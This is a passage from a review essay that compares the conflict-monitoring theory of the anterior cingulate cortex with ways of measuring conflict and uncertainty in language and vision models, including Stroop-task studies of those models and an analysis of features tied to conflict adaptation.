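Several earlier studies reviewed by Cipolotti and colleagues did link the ACC to Stroop performance. In a study of 15 patients who had undergone cingulotomy, an operation that destroys a small amount of tissue in and around the ACC on both sides of the brain, those with larger ACC lesions did worse. A study that mapped the lesions of 63 patients implicated the ACC and the left frontal pole. Another reported impairments in 36 patients with right-hemisphere tumours after surgeons removed parts of the right cingulate cortex and the middle frontal gyrus. However, a comparison of 16 patients with ACC damage and 15 without found no significant difference.

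The positive results are hard to attribute to the ACC alone. The tumour operations also removed lateral frontal tissue, and a larger cingulotomy lesion may damage more of the surrounding connections. Cingulotomy targets the cingulum bundle, a tract of fibres, to disconnect emotional regions from the frontal cortex. According to the 2026 review *Circuit-based neuromodulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder*, tests decades after cingulotomy found no obvious deficits in an early group of patients. General tests could easily miss a subtle change in control, but a person who had lost an essential part of the control system should have obvious problems.

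Damage can also affect the brain's response to errors without removing the ability to notice them. Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling*, studied seven patients with lesions in the rostral ACC, which lies further forward than the dorsal part. The patients had impaired rapid error monitoring, as measured with the ERN, but could still report their errors aloud. They must therefore have been able to use other information to recognise an error a little later.

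### A redundant monitor or one that only adjusts control

The recordings and the lesion data are consistent if the ACC monitors conflict but other parts of the brain can compensate for damage to it. The patients in the large study had damage on only one side, so the ACC in the other hemisphere was usually intact. Cingulotomy damages both sides, which might explain why lesion size mattered in those patients. Regions outside the ACC that carry conflict signals might also take over.

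Cipolotti and colleagues reply that the theory gives the ACC a central role, so a supporting contribution would not fit it. This is a good argument against the claim that conflict monitoring depends on the ACC, but a weaker one against the idea that the brain monitors conflict somewhere, since the formula for conflict does not specify a location.

Another possibility is that the ACC adjusts control from one trial to the next but is not needed to give the right answer on any particular trial. Cipolotti and colleagues answer that a failure of either function should lower the overall score. The equation by Botvinick and colleagues supports them. If damage sets the conflict signal to zero, control gradually falls to the constant β. With λ = 0.95, as in the Stroop simulation, only 36% of the control above β would remain after 20 trials, and less than 1% by the end of a sheet of 112 words. Patients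 without a working monitor should therefore show increasing interference.

That prediction assumes that nothing else maintains control. A patient who is told only to name ink colours, and who sees only mismatched words, can prepare for conflict from the start, which leaves little for a monitor to adjust. Because the sheet has no congruent words, the score also cannot separate interference from slow speech or measure conflict adaptation.

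A better test would mix congruent and incongruent trials and examine how performance changes from one trial to the next. Sheth and colleagues did this in 2012 with patients who had a cingulotomy, and reported that conflict adaptation disappeared after the operation. The group was small, but the result directly supports a role for the ACC in adjusting to conflict. No study as large as Cipolotti and colleagues' has repeated the test. There is fairly strong evidence that people can do the standard Stroop task without a fully intact ACC, but much weaker evidence on whether they can adjust to conflict normally.

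### The objection that conflict cannot be detected

Cipolotti and colleagues also doubt that the idea of a conflict detector makes sense. They point out that language models can produce complex and appropriate responses although their design includes neither a separate controller nor a detector to activate it. Complex behaviour therefore does not require these parts to be built in, but training might still produce them. Researchers can also measure competition inside a network even if the network does not use it.

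Something can detect an event only if it could also miss it, as when a person fails to notice a flash of light. Neurons meet this condition even though they are directly connected, because a connected unit can miss an event if its input is noisy or damaged. The error neurons, for example, have an AUROC of about 0.6, so they often fail to distinguish an error from a correct response. This counts against the argument that neurons do not observe each other because they are directly connected.

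The most important argument is that conflict cannot be defined apart from the whole system. Whether two actions conflict depends on the person's goal as well as on whether the muscles can perform both. Cipolotti and colleagues give the example of someone who types the wrong last letter of "kilo". Hitting L is no better than hitting T, even though L is next to O on the keyboard. A useful conflict signal would therefore have to reflect how every possible action relates to the goal. Working that out is the controller's job, so the controller would have to produce the signal that is supposed to guide it.

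They add that a controller can learn which choice is correct only from the final outcome, because the system doesn't contain the right answer. But they accept that a system that learns from outcomes may organise itself in any way that works, so it could in principle develop a part that responds to competition.

The charge of circularity is less serious for the original theory than it seems, because the conflict unit only has to register competition between responses, not which response serves the goal. Conflict in the Stroop network does depend on the controller, since the colour-naming unit affects how active each response is. But this is no more incoherent than a thermostat measuring a temperature that depends on the heater it controls.

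The objection is therefore a strong reason not to treat competition alone as a sign of error, though researchers can still measure competition.

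## Ways to measure conflict in a trained network

Botvinick and colleagues computed conflict from a list of possible responses, an activity for each response, and a weight for each pair that specified how strongly the two inhibited each other. A language model's list of possible responses is its entire vocabulary, often 50,000 tokens or more, and most of them don't answer a given question. Researchers therefore often compare only a few tokens, such as the letters A to D in a multiple-choice test.

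The nearest counterpart to a response's activity is its logit. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, write the step that produces it as a dot product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results:

logit of token i = eᵢ · h

Here h is the final hidden state, and eᵢ is the output embedding of token i, a vector the model has learned. No weight connects one output token to another, so the third ingredient is missing.

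### Margin, entropy and energy

The simplest measure of conflict is the margin, the difference between the two highest logits or probabilities. A small margin indicates high conflict. The margin does not depend on the other answers, so it is the same for a three-way tie as for a two-way tie.

Entropy takes every answer into account:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Two equally probable answers give 1 bit, four give 2 bits, and a certain answer gives 0. Entropy thus meets Berlyne's requirements about number and equality, but not the one about absolute activation, which is why he multiplied it by the average activation. Another option is an energy like Hopfield's, summed over all pairs of answers:

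E = Σ max(0, zᵢ) × max(0, zⱼ) × cᵢⱼ

Here zᵢ and zⱼ are the logits of answers i and j, and cᵢⱼ is 1 if the two answers cannot both be right and 0 if they can. Negative logits count as zero, as negative activity does in the flanker simulations. The researcher has to choose the values of c, because the network does not contain them.

Suppose a question has three possible answers, only one of which can be right. One prompt gives them logits of 8, 8 and 0, and another gives them 1, 1 and −7. For Berlyne's measure, the table uses the average of the top two logits as the activation.

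| Measure | Logits 8, 8, 0 | Logits 1, 1, −7 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy | 1.0 bits | 1.0 bits |
| Entropy × average activation | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| Energy (here the product of the top two) | 64 | 1 |

Every logit in the second set is 7 lower than in the first, so the softmax function gives both sets the probabilities 0.4999, 0.4999 and 0.0002. Because entropy depends only on the probabilities, it cannot distinguish two strongly supported answers from two weakly supported ones.

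### Whether the size of a logit means anything

The difference between 64 and 1 is informative only if a high logit means strong support, and standard training does not ensure this. Stollenwerk and colleagues describe subtracting the average output embedding from every output embedding. This shifts all the logits for a prompt by the same amount, so that their mean becomes zero, but leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged. Two models can therefore behave identically and still differ in energy. In a model with only the three tokens above, the subtraction would change both sets of logits to 2.67, 2.67 and −5.33, and the energy would be 7.1 for both prompts.

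*Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that logits reflect how much relevant material a model saw in training. It splits the training loss into a part that rewards evidence for the right token and a part that limits the size of the logits. But the parts still add up to the original loss, which stays the same when all logits rise by the same amount. *Evidential Transformation Network* (Chun, Park and colleagues, 2026) proves for an idealised model that this loss can approach zero whether the total evidence stays finite or grows without limit.

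If two answers are tied and the first is right, a training step raises its logit and lowers the other's by about the same amount, so their sum stays about the same. Familiar prompts could still end up with higher logits, because the model's weights affect many prompts at once. This has to be tested in each model.

Very large logits can make training unstable, so developers restrict them. Google's Gemma 2 keeps them between −30 and 30. Several other models use a penalty called z-loss, which pushes the logarithm of the softmax denominator towards zero. If that logarithm were zero on every prompt, each logit would equal the logarithm of its probability, and the logits would contain no information about strength of support beyond the probabilities.

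### Conflicting evidence and missing evidence

Evidential deep learning deals with this problem by training a network to output an amount of evidence for each answer, with a loss that regulates the total. Hu, Ou and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks*, use these amounts to separate vacuity, which is a lack of evidence, from dissonance, which is conflict between pieces of evidence. The strength of an answer is its evidence plus 1, and S is the sum of the strengths of all K answers. The belief bᵢ in an answer is its evidence divided by S. The two measures are:

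vacuity = K / S

dissonance = Σᵢ bᵢ × [Σⱼ bⱼ × Bal(i, j)] / Σⱼ bⱼ, where j runs over all answers except i

Bal(i, j) = 1 − |bᵢ − bⱼ| / (bᵢ + bⱼ)

The balance term, Bal, is 1 when two beliefs are equal and 0 when one of them is zero. With only two answers, dissonance is twice the smaller belief.

Strengths of 50, 50 and 50 give a vacuity of 0.02 and a dissonance of 0.98. Strengths of 1, 1 and 1 mean there is no evidence, so vacuity is 1 and dissonance is 0. Entropy is 1.58 bits in both cases. Real inputs often fall in between. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of an image that a network could not clearly classify as a cat or a dog, which had a dissonance of 0.70 and a vacuity of 0.28.

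If the positive logits in the earlier example count as evidence, the strong tie has a dissonance of 0.84 and a vacuity of 0.16, while the weak tie has a dissonance of 0.40 and a vacuity of 0.60. These values depend on how the researcher converts logits into evidence. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) shows that any softmax classifier fits a simplified evidential framework in which the evidence for each option is the exponential of its logit. With that conversion, the strong tie would have about 1,100 times as much evidence as the weak one, instead of 8 times. *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) warns that vacuity also depends on the number of options. For example, a total evidence of 8 gives a vacuity of 0.33 with four options and 0.56 with ten.

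Ma, Chen and colleagues applied these ideas to ordinary language models without retraining them. When they asked a LLaMA-2 model to name a president, the most probable first token had a probability of only 0.377, because the model had learned the names of many presidents. A question about the future of the universe produced a much more probable answer, although nobody knows the right one. Their method, LogTokU, treats the highest logits as evidence. For each token, it computes a form of vacuity and the average entropy that the evidence implies. Reliability is 1 divided by the product of the two.

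On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, LogTokU detected wrong answers from six models with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.80, compared with 0.64 to 0.73 for entropy. In a second test, the models labelled the emotions in tweets, which can have more than one correct label. Using vacuity to decide whether to add a second label gave scores 1.6 to 11.4 percentage points higher than the best alternative.

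These results do not support using conflict as a warning of errors. If only the top two tokens count, LogTokU's formula gives the tie at 8 a reliability of 13.6 and the tie at 1 a reliability of 4. The tie at 8 also has the higher energy, so an alarm based on energy would treat it as the less reliable of the two. LogTokU's ranking makes sense when a question has several good answers, but if only one answer can be right, even a strong tie gives the model at best an even chance of picking it.

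Measuring the amount of evidence helped little in other tests. Chun and colleagues trained a small network to rescale the logits of Llama-3.1-8B for each input, so that their total would reflect evidence. They used the area under the precision-recall curve to score how well each measure identified right answers. About 90% of the answers were right, so a useless measure would score about 0.90. On a reading test, total evidence scored 0.960, but the highest probability scored 0.976. In *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (2026), vacuity correlated with people's disagreement about sentence pairs (0.35), but ordinary entropy correlated slightly better (0.39).

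Strength of support may be easier to measure one step earlier, before the model adds up the contributions to each logit. A logit of 2 can result from 3 points of support and 1 of opposition, or from 30 and 28. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, use the features in the final hidden state as evidence for or against each output token. They define conflict as strong evidence both for and against the same token, and ignorance as little evidence against any token. Botvinick's definition differs in that the conflict is between two responses.

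Huang and colleagues tested four vision-language models, which answer questions about images. For detecting hallucinations, defined here as descriptions that did not match the image, conflict had an average AUROC of 0.761 and entropy 0.742. But conflict did much better than entropy on one model (0.855 against 0.701) and much worse on another (0.611 against 0.755). For detecting inputs unlike the training data, ignorance reached 0.948, but conflict also reached 0.894, so the two measures do not cleanly separate the causes of failure.

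### Many wordings for one answer

A language model can be uncertain about its words without being uncertain about its answer. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and the model's first token is "Paris" with a probability of 0.40, "The" with 0.35 and "It" with 0.25. The entropy is 1.56 bits, although all three tokens may lead to the right answer. Entropy also ignores how similar the alternatives are, so a tie between "crimson" and "scarlet" has the same entropy as one between "red" and "green". *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (Walker, Pohl and colleagues, 2023) points out this limitation for the brain's estimates of continuous features such as orientation.

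Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in 2024. The model answers the question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and a second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) describes, the probability of a group is its share of the answers, and semantic entropy is the entropy of these shares.

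*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of a model whose answers for the capital of Canada are "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". The four texts name only three cities, with shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the semantic entropy is 1.5 bits. This high value is a correct warning of error, since the capital is Ottawa. If all four answers were "Toronto", the semantic entropy would be zero and the error would go unnoticed.

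Consistent errors of this kind are common. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) report that in some datasets, the model was wrong on nearly half of the questions where all its sampled answers agreed. Their method still groups answers by meaning, but it replaces the probabilities with the average negative logit of the answers' tokens. This "energy" is high when support for an answer is weak, unlike Hopfield energy, which is high when several rivals are strong.

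Semantic energy raised the AUROC over semantic entropy from 0.716 to 0.761 for Qwen3-8B on Chinese questions, and from 0.696 to 0.748 on English ones. When all the sampled answers agreed, semantic entropy was at chance by definition, while semantic energy reached 0.59 to 0.67 across two models. The study compared semantic energy only with semantic entropy, so the improvement could come from the absolute size of the logits, but the probability of the chosen tokens might have worked just as well.

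*Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) reports that semantic entropy also works less well for longer answers. Semantic entropy only records which answers belong to the same group, so it ignores how much the answers within a group vary and how far apart the groups are. The paper's alternative measures the similarity of each pair of answers, and it did better on question answering, summarization and translation.

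Repeated sampling is also slow. Huang and colleagues needed about 0.9 seconds to compare ten answers, but only 0.1 seconds to generate one. In their tests, semantic entropy had a lower average AUROC than token entropy (0.624 against 0.701). Many of those tests had fixed answer options, which leave little variation in wording for the grouping to remove. If an answer is a single token, repeated sampling only estimates probabilities that the model has already computed. It can also miss an unlikely competing answer. If that answer has a probability of 5%, ten samples will miss it about 60% of the time.

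### Disagreement between layers

Another approach is to look for conflict within a single run. The logit lens applies the model's final step to the hidden state at an earlier layer to see which token the model would choose if it stopped there. If the result is "red" at early layers and "green" at later ones, both answers have had some support. According to *PatchLens*, however, the lens shows only what information is present at a layer. The model may not use that information, and later layers may overwrite it.

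Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping*, use the lens to measure reversals. They compute how much each layer changes the probabilities, then compare the direction of that change with the one before:

change at layer j = p(j) − p(j−1)

agreement = cosine of the angle between the changes at layers j and j−1

If one layer shifts 0.2 of the probability from "red" to "green" and the next shifts 0.1 back, their agreement, measured by the cosine between the two changes, is −1. A reversal of 0.001 would also give −1, because the cosine ignores the size of the changes.

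When agreement fell below a threshold, Li and colleagues partly replaced that layer's hidden state with the previous one. This raised LLaMA3-8B's accuracy on one version of TruthfulQA from 39.7% to 41.7%. The small gain suggests that some reversals are harmful, but the researchers did not test whether reversals distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

*Listen to the Layers* (Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares hidden states across the middle third of the layers and favours wordings whose hidden states change less. The method raised a Llama 3 model's combined score for truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA by 12.4 percentage points. But hidden states can change a lot while the favoured answer stays the same, so this is even less like a measure of response conflict.

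*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) tested more directly whether errors look different across layers, using a refined version of the lens on five models and 11 multiple-choice datasets. The probability of the chosen answer rose abruptly at similar layers whether the answer was right or wrong, though it then stayed somewhat lower for wrong answers. Models tended to settle on wrong answers slightly later, but most of the correlations were below 0.3.

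Earlier layers do not seem to give a clearer warning of errors than the final layer. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) found that uncertainty began to separate hallucinated from correct answers several layers before the end, but did so most clearly at the final layer.

### What a language model lacks

In the Stroop network, a rise in the activity of "red" inhibits "green". In a language model, the logit of "red" can rise from 5 to 6 while the logit of "green" stays at 7, and the probability of "green" falls only because the softmax function divides by a larger total. Training produces something closer to inhibition. Ma, Chen and colleagues point out that when a training text names Barack Obama as a president, the update lowers the probability of "George", even though George Washington would also be a correct answer. Two answers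 can therefore compete for probability without being incompatible.

The Stroop network also settles over many cycles, so conflict has a duration and a peak. A transformer runs each layer only once per token. The layers provide a sequence of states, but the model chooses its token after the last one, so the conflict that follows an error in the flanker simulations could only appear as the model writes further tokens. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) measures how much the output probabilities change from one token to the next, and reports that sudden jumps tend to precede failures. These jumps are hard to interpret as conflict, because successive tokens have different roles in a sentence and their probabilities should differ even without conflict.

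A standard transformer has no built-in conflict monitor. Researchers calculate the entropy of its next-token predictions from outside, and no part of the network uses the result to strengthen control. High entropy makes the next token more variable if the system samples it, but it does not make the model process the question for longer. Walker and colleagues list four criteria for deciding whether brain activity represents uncertainty: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. Entropy that only researchers use can be sensitive to conflict, but it does not meet the functionality criterion because the network does not use it.

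## Stroop tasks given to language and vision models

Measuring conflict in a language model requires a set of answers that cannot all be right, which most questions do not provide. A Stroop item provides one, and the researcher knows the right answer and the main competing answer before running the model. The researcher can also compare the item with a congruent one.

### Colour words as text

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave a written Stroop task to 54 language models with 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters (the numbers that a network learns in training). A text prompt has no ink colour, so each item paired a colour word with a colour label, and the model had to name the label and ignore the word. The human data for comparison come from 521 people who did an ordinary Stroop task in an earlier study.

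| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on congruent trials | 92.6% | 97.6% |
| Accuracy on incongruent trials | 55.5% | 92.5% |
| Incongruent trials answered with the word itself | 37.6% | 4.2% |

The models answered with the word in about 84% of their errors on incongruent trials, so most of these errors came from the competing answer rather than from general confusion.

Because the models failed so often, conflict in an item was a better warning of errors for them than for people. If half of all trials were incongruent, an alarm that went off on every incongruent trial would have an AUROC of about 0.74 at the models' average error rates, and 45% of its warnings would be right. At the human error rates, its AUROC would be about 0.64, and 7.5% of its warnings would be right.

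The nine models with 27 billion parameters or more performed much more like people. They gave the word as their answer 8.9 percentage points more often than people did, compared with 33.4 points for all models. Their accuracy fell only 4.3 points more than people's on incongruent trials, a difference that was not statistically reliable. However, Hou and colleagues found no reliable relationship between size and interference across all the models.

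A model can get congruent trials right by reading the word, so high accuracy on them does not show that it understood the task. Nobody gave the written version to people. In that version the label and the word are both text, so the models cannot have favoured the word for the reason usually given for human interference, which is that people have more practice at reading than at naming colours.

### Images with conflicting words

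*Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 models on a benchmark of 4,410 tasks with images. Some were standard Stroop and flanker displays, and others used realistic pictures, such as a tennis racket labeled "skateboard" or a giraffe in the ocean with a question about where giraffes live. Average accuracy fell from 85.2% on congruent items to 56.7% on incongruent ones. In "squared" versions, which add a second conflict to each item, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 29.7%.

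The "computation" in the paper's title refers to the number of parameters. On the standard Stroop and flanker tasks, small models did much worse on incongruent items than on congruent ones, while the largest models did about equally well on both. On the squared tasks, small models were at chance on both kinds. Larger models were above chance on congruent items but below chance on incongruent ones, so they were systematically choosing the wrong answer instead of guessing.

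Wang and colleagues compare this pattern to results from experiments that force people to respond at a set time. People guess if they have less than about 200 milliseconds. Between 200 and 400 milliseconds, the irrelevant feature misleads them, and with more time they recover. On this view, a larger model is like a person with more time, and a squared task is like a standard task with less time.

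The comparison is loose because a person can spend extra time on a difficult item, while a model's parameter count is the same for every item. Larger models may also understand the instructions better or recognise colours more reliably. The results therefore show that larger models handle conflict better, but not that any model does more processing on an item because it contains conflict.

Reasoning models offer a closer comparison because they can write more before they answer. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *Strong Memory, Weak Control* that two small reasoning models did better on a flanker task, but not on a card-sorting task in which the rule changes without warning. The models also reasoned at excessive length on simple tasks, so a long response did not necessarily mean the item was difficult.

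Models do not always favour text over other information. On the labelled objects, 35 of the 47 models that Wang and colleagues tested were clearly better at reading the label than at naming the object. On the Stroop images, however, 37 of the 43 models they compared were about equally good at naming the word and the colour. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, gave four models images with mismatched captions. Two of them, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision, lost far more accuracy when reporting the caption than when reporting the image.

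The wording of the prompt can also greatly change a model's score. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, tested Qwen2-VL-7B, an older model, on 90 incongruent Stroop images. It named the ink colour correctly in 31.1% of them when the prompt told it to ignore the written word, and in 60.0% when a shorter prompt asked only for the ink colour. Across further prompts, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. The images and the model's weights were the same each time, so a low Stroop score may reflect the prompt as much as the model's ability to handle conflict.

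Teker and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. For incongruent images, CLIP chose the right caption 97.8% of the time when the ten options each named a different word, but only 20.0% of the time when they each named a different ink colour. When scrambled letters replaced the colour words, about 78% of its choices matched the ink, so it could usually detect the colour when no colour word competed with it.

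To find out why the word dominates, the researchers averaged CLIP's activity over all images with a given word or a given ink colour. The patterns for words were about twice as strong as those for ink colours (6.36 against 2.99) and more distinct from one another. Replacing one word's pattern with another's changed which of the two words CLIP scored higher in every case, while the same replacement for ink colours worked in only 36.7% of cases. The imbalance resembles the one between the word and colour pathways in Cohen and Huston's Stroop network. It explains why one feature dominates, but it is not a signal that the two features conflict.

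### Long lists of words

Interference can also grow as a task continues, according to *AI fails classic attention test*, a PNAS Nexus news release about a study by Suketu Patel and colleagues. The researchers showed models lists of colour words in mismatched ink. GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly with five words, 57% with ten and 15% with forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to twenty words but dropped to 24% at forty. The release reports similar results for the newer GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5.

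The study's abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, attributes the collapse to a failure to increase control as interference rises. This is plausible because accuracy stayed high on congruent lists, but a model can get those right by reading the words, even if it can no longer match each word to its ink colour. A list of forty coloured rectangles would show whether the models can still match colours to positions when there is nothing to read.

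The collapse also depends on how a model does the task. TechRadar reports that GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode can write and run a program that completes the test without errors. The program avoids the conflict because it can measure the colour of the pixels without reading the words.

### Interference that leaves the answer unchanged

Accuracy misses any interference that is too weak to change the answer. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measures such interference in text by giving familiar words new meanings. In one example, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model has to complete a sentence with a word related to "doctor". The right answer is "forest", and the distractor, which fits the usual meaning, is "hospital". In a neutral version, a bland word such as "class" replaces "doctor", while both possible answers stay the same. Interference is the amount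 by which the conflict reduces the model's preference for the right answer:

preference = ln P(right answer) − ln P(distractor)

interference = average preference in neutral prompts − preference in the conflict prompt

For a small Gemma model, the preference for "forest" over "hospital" was 16.8 in the neutral prompt with "class" and 8.0 in the conflict prompt, so interference was about 8.8. Even in the conflict prompt, the model assigned "forest" about 3,000 times the probability of "hospital". Interference was strong, but there was almost no risk of the model choosing the distractor, so an alarm triggered by the drop would have been false.

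Average interference was positive in all 11 models that Wang tested, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71. It was weaker in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. Interference was stronger on items where the model had a stronger preference for the distractor without a new definition, as one would expect if a habit competes with an instruction. This relationship did not hold for antonyms, as when "small" is redefined to mean "big".

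In five of the smaller models, Wang patched antonym items by copying hidden states from the neutral prompt to the conflict prompt at three positions: the word being defined, its new meaning, and the later question about the word. This restored nearly all of the lost preference. In four of these models, the distractor's logit fell by 3.1 to 5.6, while the right answer's logit changed by less than 2. This suggests that the conflict had mainly strengthened the distractor, but the evidence is not conclusive, because part of a change in logits can be a shift that affects every token equally.

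Taking the hidden state for the new meaning from a different item also lowered the distractor's logit, but it lowered the right answer's logit even more. Lowering the distractor's logit is therefore not enough if the right answer's logit also falls.

Wang's measure reflects response conflict more closely than accuracy does, but it would be hard to use to warn of errors because it needs a neutral version of the same prompt, which a system in ordinary use does not have. The experiments also compared only two given answers, so they do not show how often interference leads to an error when a model writes freely.

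### Conflict adaptation and a candidate signal

*Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025) comes closest to searching a trained network for a signal like the ACC's. It tests whether models handle a conflict better just after another conflict, as people do, and then looks for features inside one model that respond to the earlier conflict.

Each image showed two colour words, side by side or one above the other, and the model had to name both ink colours in order. The four kinds of image were named for whether the first and second words were congruent (C) or incongruent (I). A CI image might show RED in red followed by BLUE in green, and an II image might show YELLOW in pink followed by BLUE in green. The correct second answer is "green" in both cases, and only the first word differs.

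Hu used six colours and never repeated a colour between the two words, either as a word or as ink, so repeated stimuli cannot explain the results. For each arrangement of the words, the design gives 30 CC images, 120 CI, 120 IC and 360 II.

Hu measured the log probability that 13 vision-language models gave to the correct second colour. It was higher on II images than on CI images in all but one model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which answered every item correctly. Hu suspects that the task was too easy for this model to show the effect. That is possible, but Qwen2.5-VL-32B also answered every item correctly and did show the effect.

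Hu bases the claim of adaptation only on the comparison of II and CI images, which covers half of the human pattern. People also benefit less from a congruent trial when it follows an incongruent one. Testing for this effect would mean comparing the second answers on IC and CC images.

To look for the mechanism, Hu used transcoders to extract sparse features from InternVL 3.5 4B. The procedure for finding conflict features had three steps:

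1. Average each feature's activity over all II images and over all CI images.
2. Subtract the CI average from the II average, which leaves the features that depend on whether the first word was incongruent.
3. Link features in different layers that become active together, and treat each connected group as a unit.

This produced a group of features in layers 24 and 25 that was more active on II images. Hu then ablated the group and counted errors on the second word.

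| Image | Errors before removal | Errors after removal |
|---|---|---|
| CI | 17.5% | 59.2% |
| II | 2.5% | 20.8% |

Errors on congruent second words hardly changed. The features, or the activity that the transcoders use them to describe, therefore strongly affect how the model handles incongruent words, though it is less clear what they do.

### Monitoring, resolving or remembering the task

The features might monitor conflict, as the ACC does in the original theory. In that theory, conflict on the first word strengthens control, so the second word should produce less conflict in an II image than in a CI image. The error rates before removal fit this prediction. But a monitor of conflict on the second word should then be less active on II images, and these features were more active. In the 1999 flanker experiment, the ACC was less active on II trials than on CI trials.

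The features might instead respond to the conflict on the first word, which is present only in II images. Hu plots their activity token by token but does not test which of the two words it relates to. The subtraction also does not remove a difference in the number of colours. An II image contains four different colours, counting both words and inks, while a CI image contains three, so a feature that responds to the variety of colours would pass the same test.

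The advantage of II over CI images remained after the features were removed, which counts against the idea that they carry a warning from the first word to the second. If they did, removing them should have eliminated the advantage, as a cingulotomy reportedly eliminated conflict adaptation in patients. The advantage grew from 15.0 to 38.4 percentage points, but it shrank when measured in odds. The odds of an error on CI images were 8.3 times those on II images before removal and 5.5 times afterwards. By either measure, most of the adaptation must depend on something other than these features.

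The large increase in errors fits better with features that help to resolve conflict, by strengthening the ink colour or suppressing the word. If the features do this, removing them should mainly cause the model to answer with the written word. But in some of the new errors, the model repeated the word "ink" in place of the second colour, which it never did before the removal. "Ink" is a word from the instructions, so the removal may have disturbed how the model follows them.

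A third possibility is therefore that the features help hold the instruction to name the ink. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated network that shows how this could produce Hu's results. The network has two parts that receive the same input. A penalty during training keeps one part simple, and it learns the most common habit, reading the word whatever the task. The other part uses the instruction and determines the final response. Without this second part, only the word-reading habit would remain, and the network would fail on incongruent colour naming but still get congruent trials right.

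In this network, the conflict is separate from the part that resolves it. Moskovitz and colleagues measure it as the divergence between the response probabilities of the two parts:

divergence = Σ p(response) × ln [p(response) / q(response)]

Here p is the probability from the part that uses the instruction, and q is that from the habit part. If the first part gives "green" 0.9 and "red" 0.1, and the habit part gives the reverse, the divergence is 1.76. If both give "green" 0.9, it is zero. In the simulation, divergence was highest on incongruent colour-naming trials, and it varied across trial types much as the network's response times did. It can be high even when the final response is nearly certain and correct, so it measures how strongly the network had to override a habit, not how likely the answer is to be wrong.

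Two further tests could help separate these possibilities in Hu's model. One is to ask the model to read the words instead of naming the ink. Features that hold only the ink instruction should then matter little, while those that hold instructions in general should still matter. The other is to use neutral words, such as TABLE in green ink. Naming the ink still requires the instruction, but the word doesn't suggest a competing colour, so removing features that only resolve conflict should have little effect.

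A simpler explanation is also possible. Setting the features in layers 24 and 25 to zero may damage the model's processing in general, which would affect difficult items first, and incongruent items are the difficult ones here. These features were dense, meaning that they were active in many different contexts, and Hu found no clear description of what they represent. Hu does not report the effect of removing other equally active features, so the experiment cannot rule out general damage.

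The transcoders add to the uncertainty because they were made for Qwen 3 4B, the language model on which InternVL is built, and training on images had changed that model's weights. Hu argues that the features remain meaningful in the new model because removing them had clear effects. Those effects show that the removed activity matters, but not that the transcoders divide it into the right parts. A poor fit could be one reason why the conflict features have no clear meaning.

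### Conflict that clarifies the task

Hu acknowledges that an incongruent first word may help a model understand the task. When the model gives its second answer, its first answer is part of its input. The answer "red" for RED in red fits both reading and colour naming, whereas "pink" for YELLOW in pink fits only colour naming. An II image thus provides an example of the task, and the model could do better on the second word without detecting any conflict.

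Hu explicitly told the models not to read the words, which should make misunderstanding unlikely but doesn't rule it out. Teker and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL did worse when told to ignore the word.

Using a neutral first word would distinguish between the two explanations. Answering "pink" to TABLE shown in pink makes the task as clear as answering "pink" to YELLOW shown in pink, but TABLE doesn't name a competing colour. If models did equally well on the second word after TABLE and after YELLOW, clarity would be enough to explain the adaptation, but if they did better after YELLOW, conflict would have an additional effect.

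Clarity might also help explain why results from long lists seem to contradict Hu's. On an incongruent list, each correct answer gives the model another example of naming the colour, and each error gives it an example of reading the word. A few errors could therefore make further errors more likely. Hu's task ends after the second word, so errors have little chance to build up. Patel and colleagues could check this by replacing a model's early errors with the correct colours and testing whether its later answers improve.

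### Whether the features could warn of errors

Hu does not test whether the features' activity predicts which answers will be wrong, but the comparison between conditions suggests that high activity would be a poor warning of errors. The features were more active on II images, where the model got 2.5% of second words wrong, than on CI images, where it got 17.5% wrong. If there were equal numbers of II and CI images and activity separated the two conditions perfectly, using high activity to predict errors would give an AUROC of about 0.29, worse than chance. Low activity would be the better warning, as would be expected if the features indicated that control was in place.

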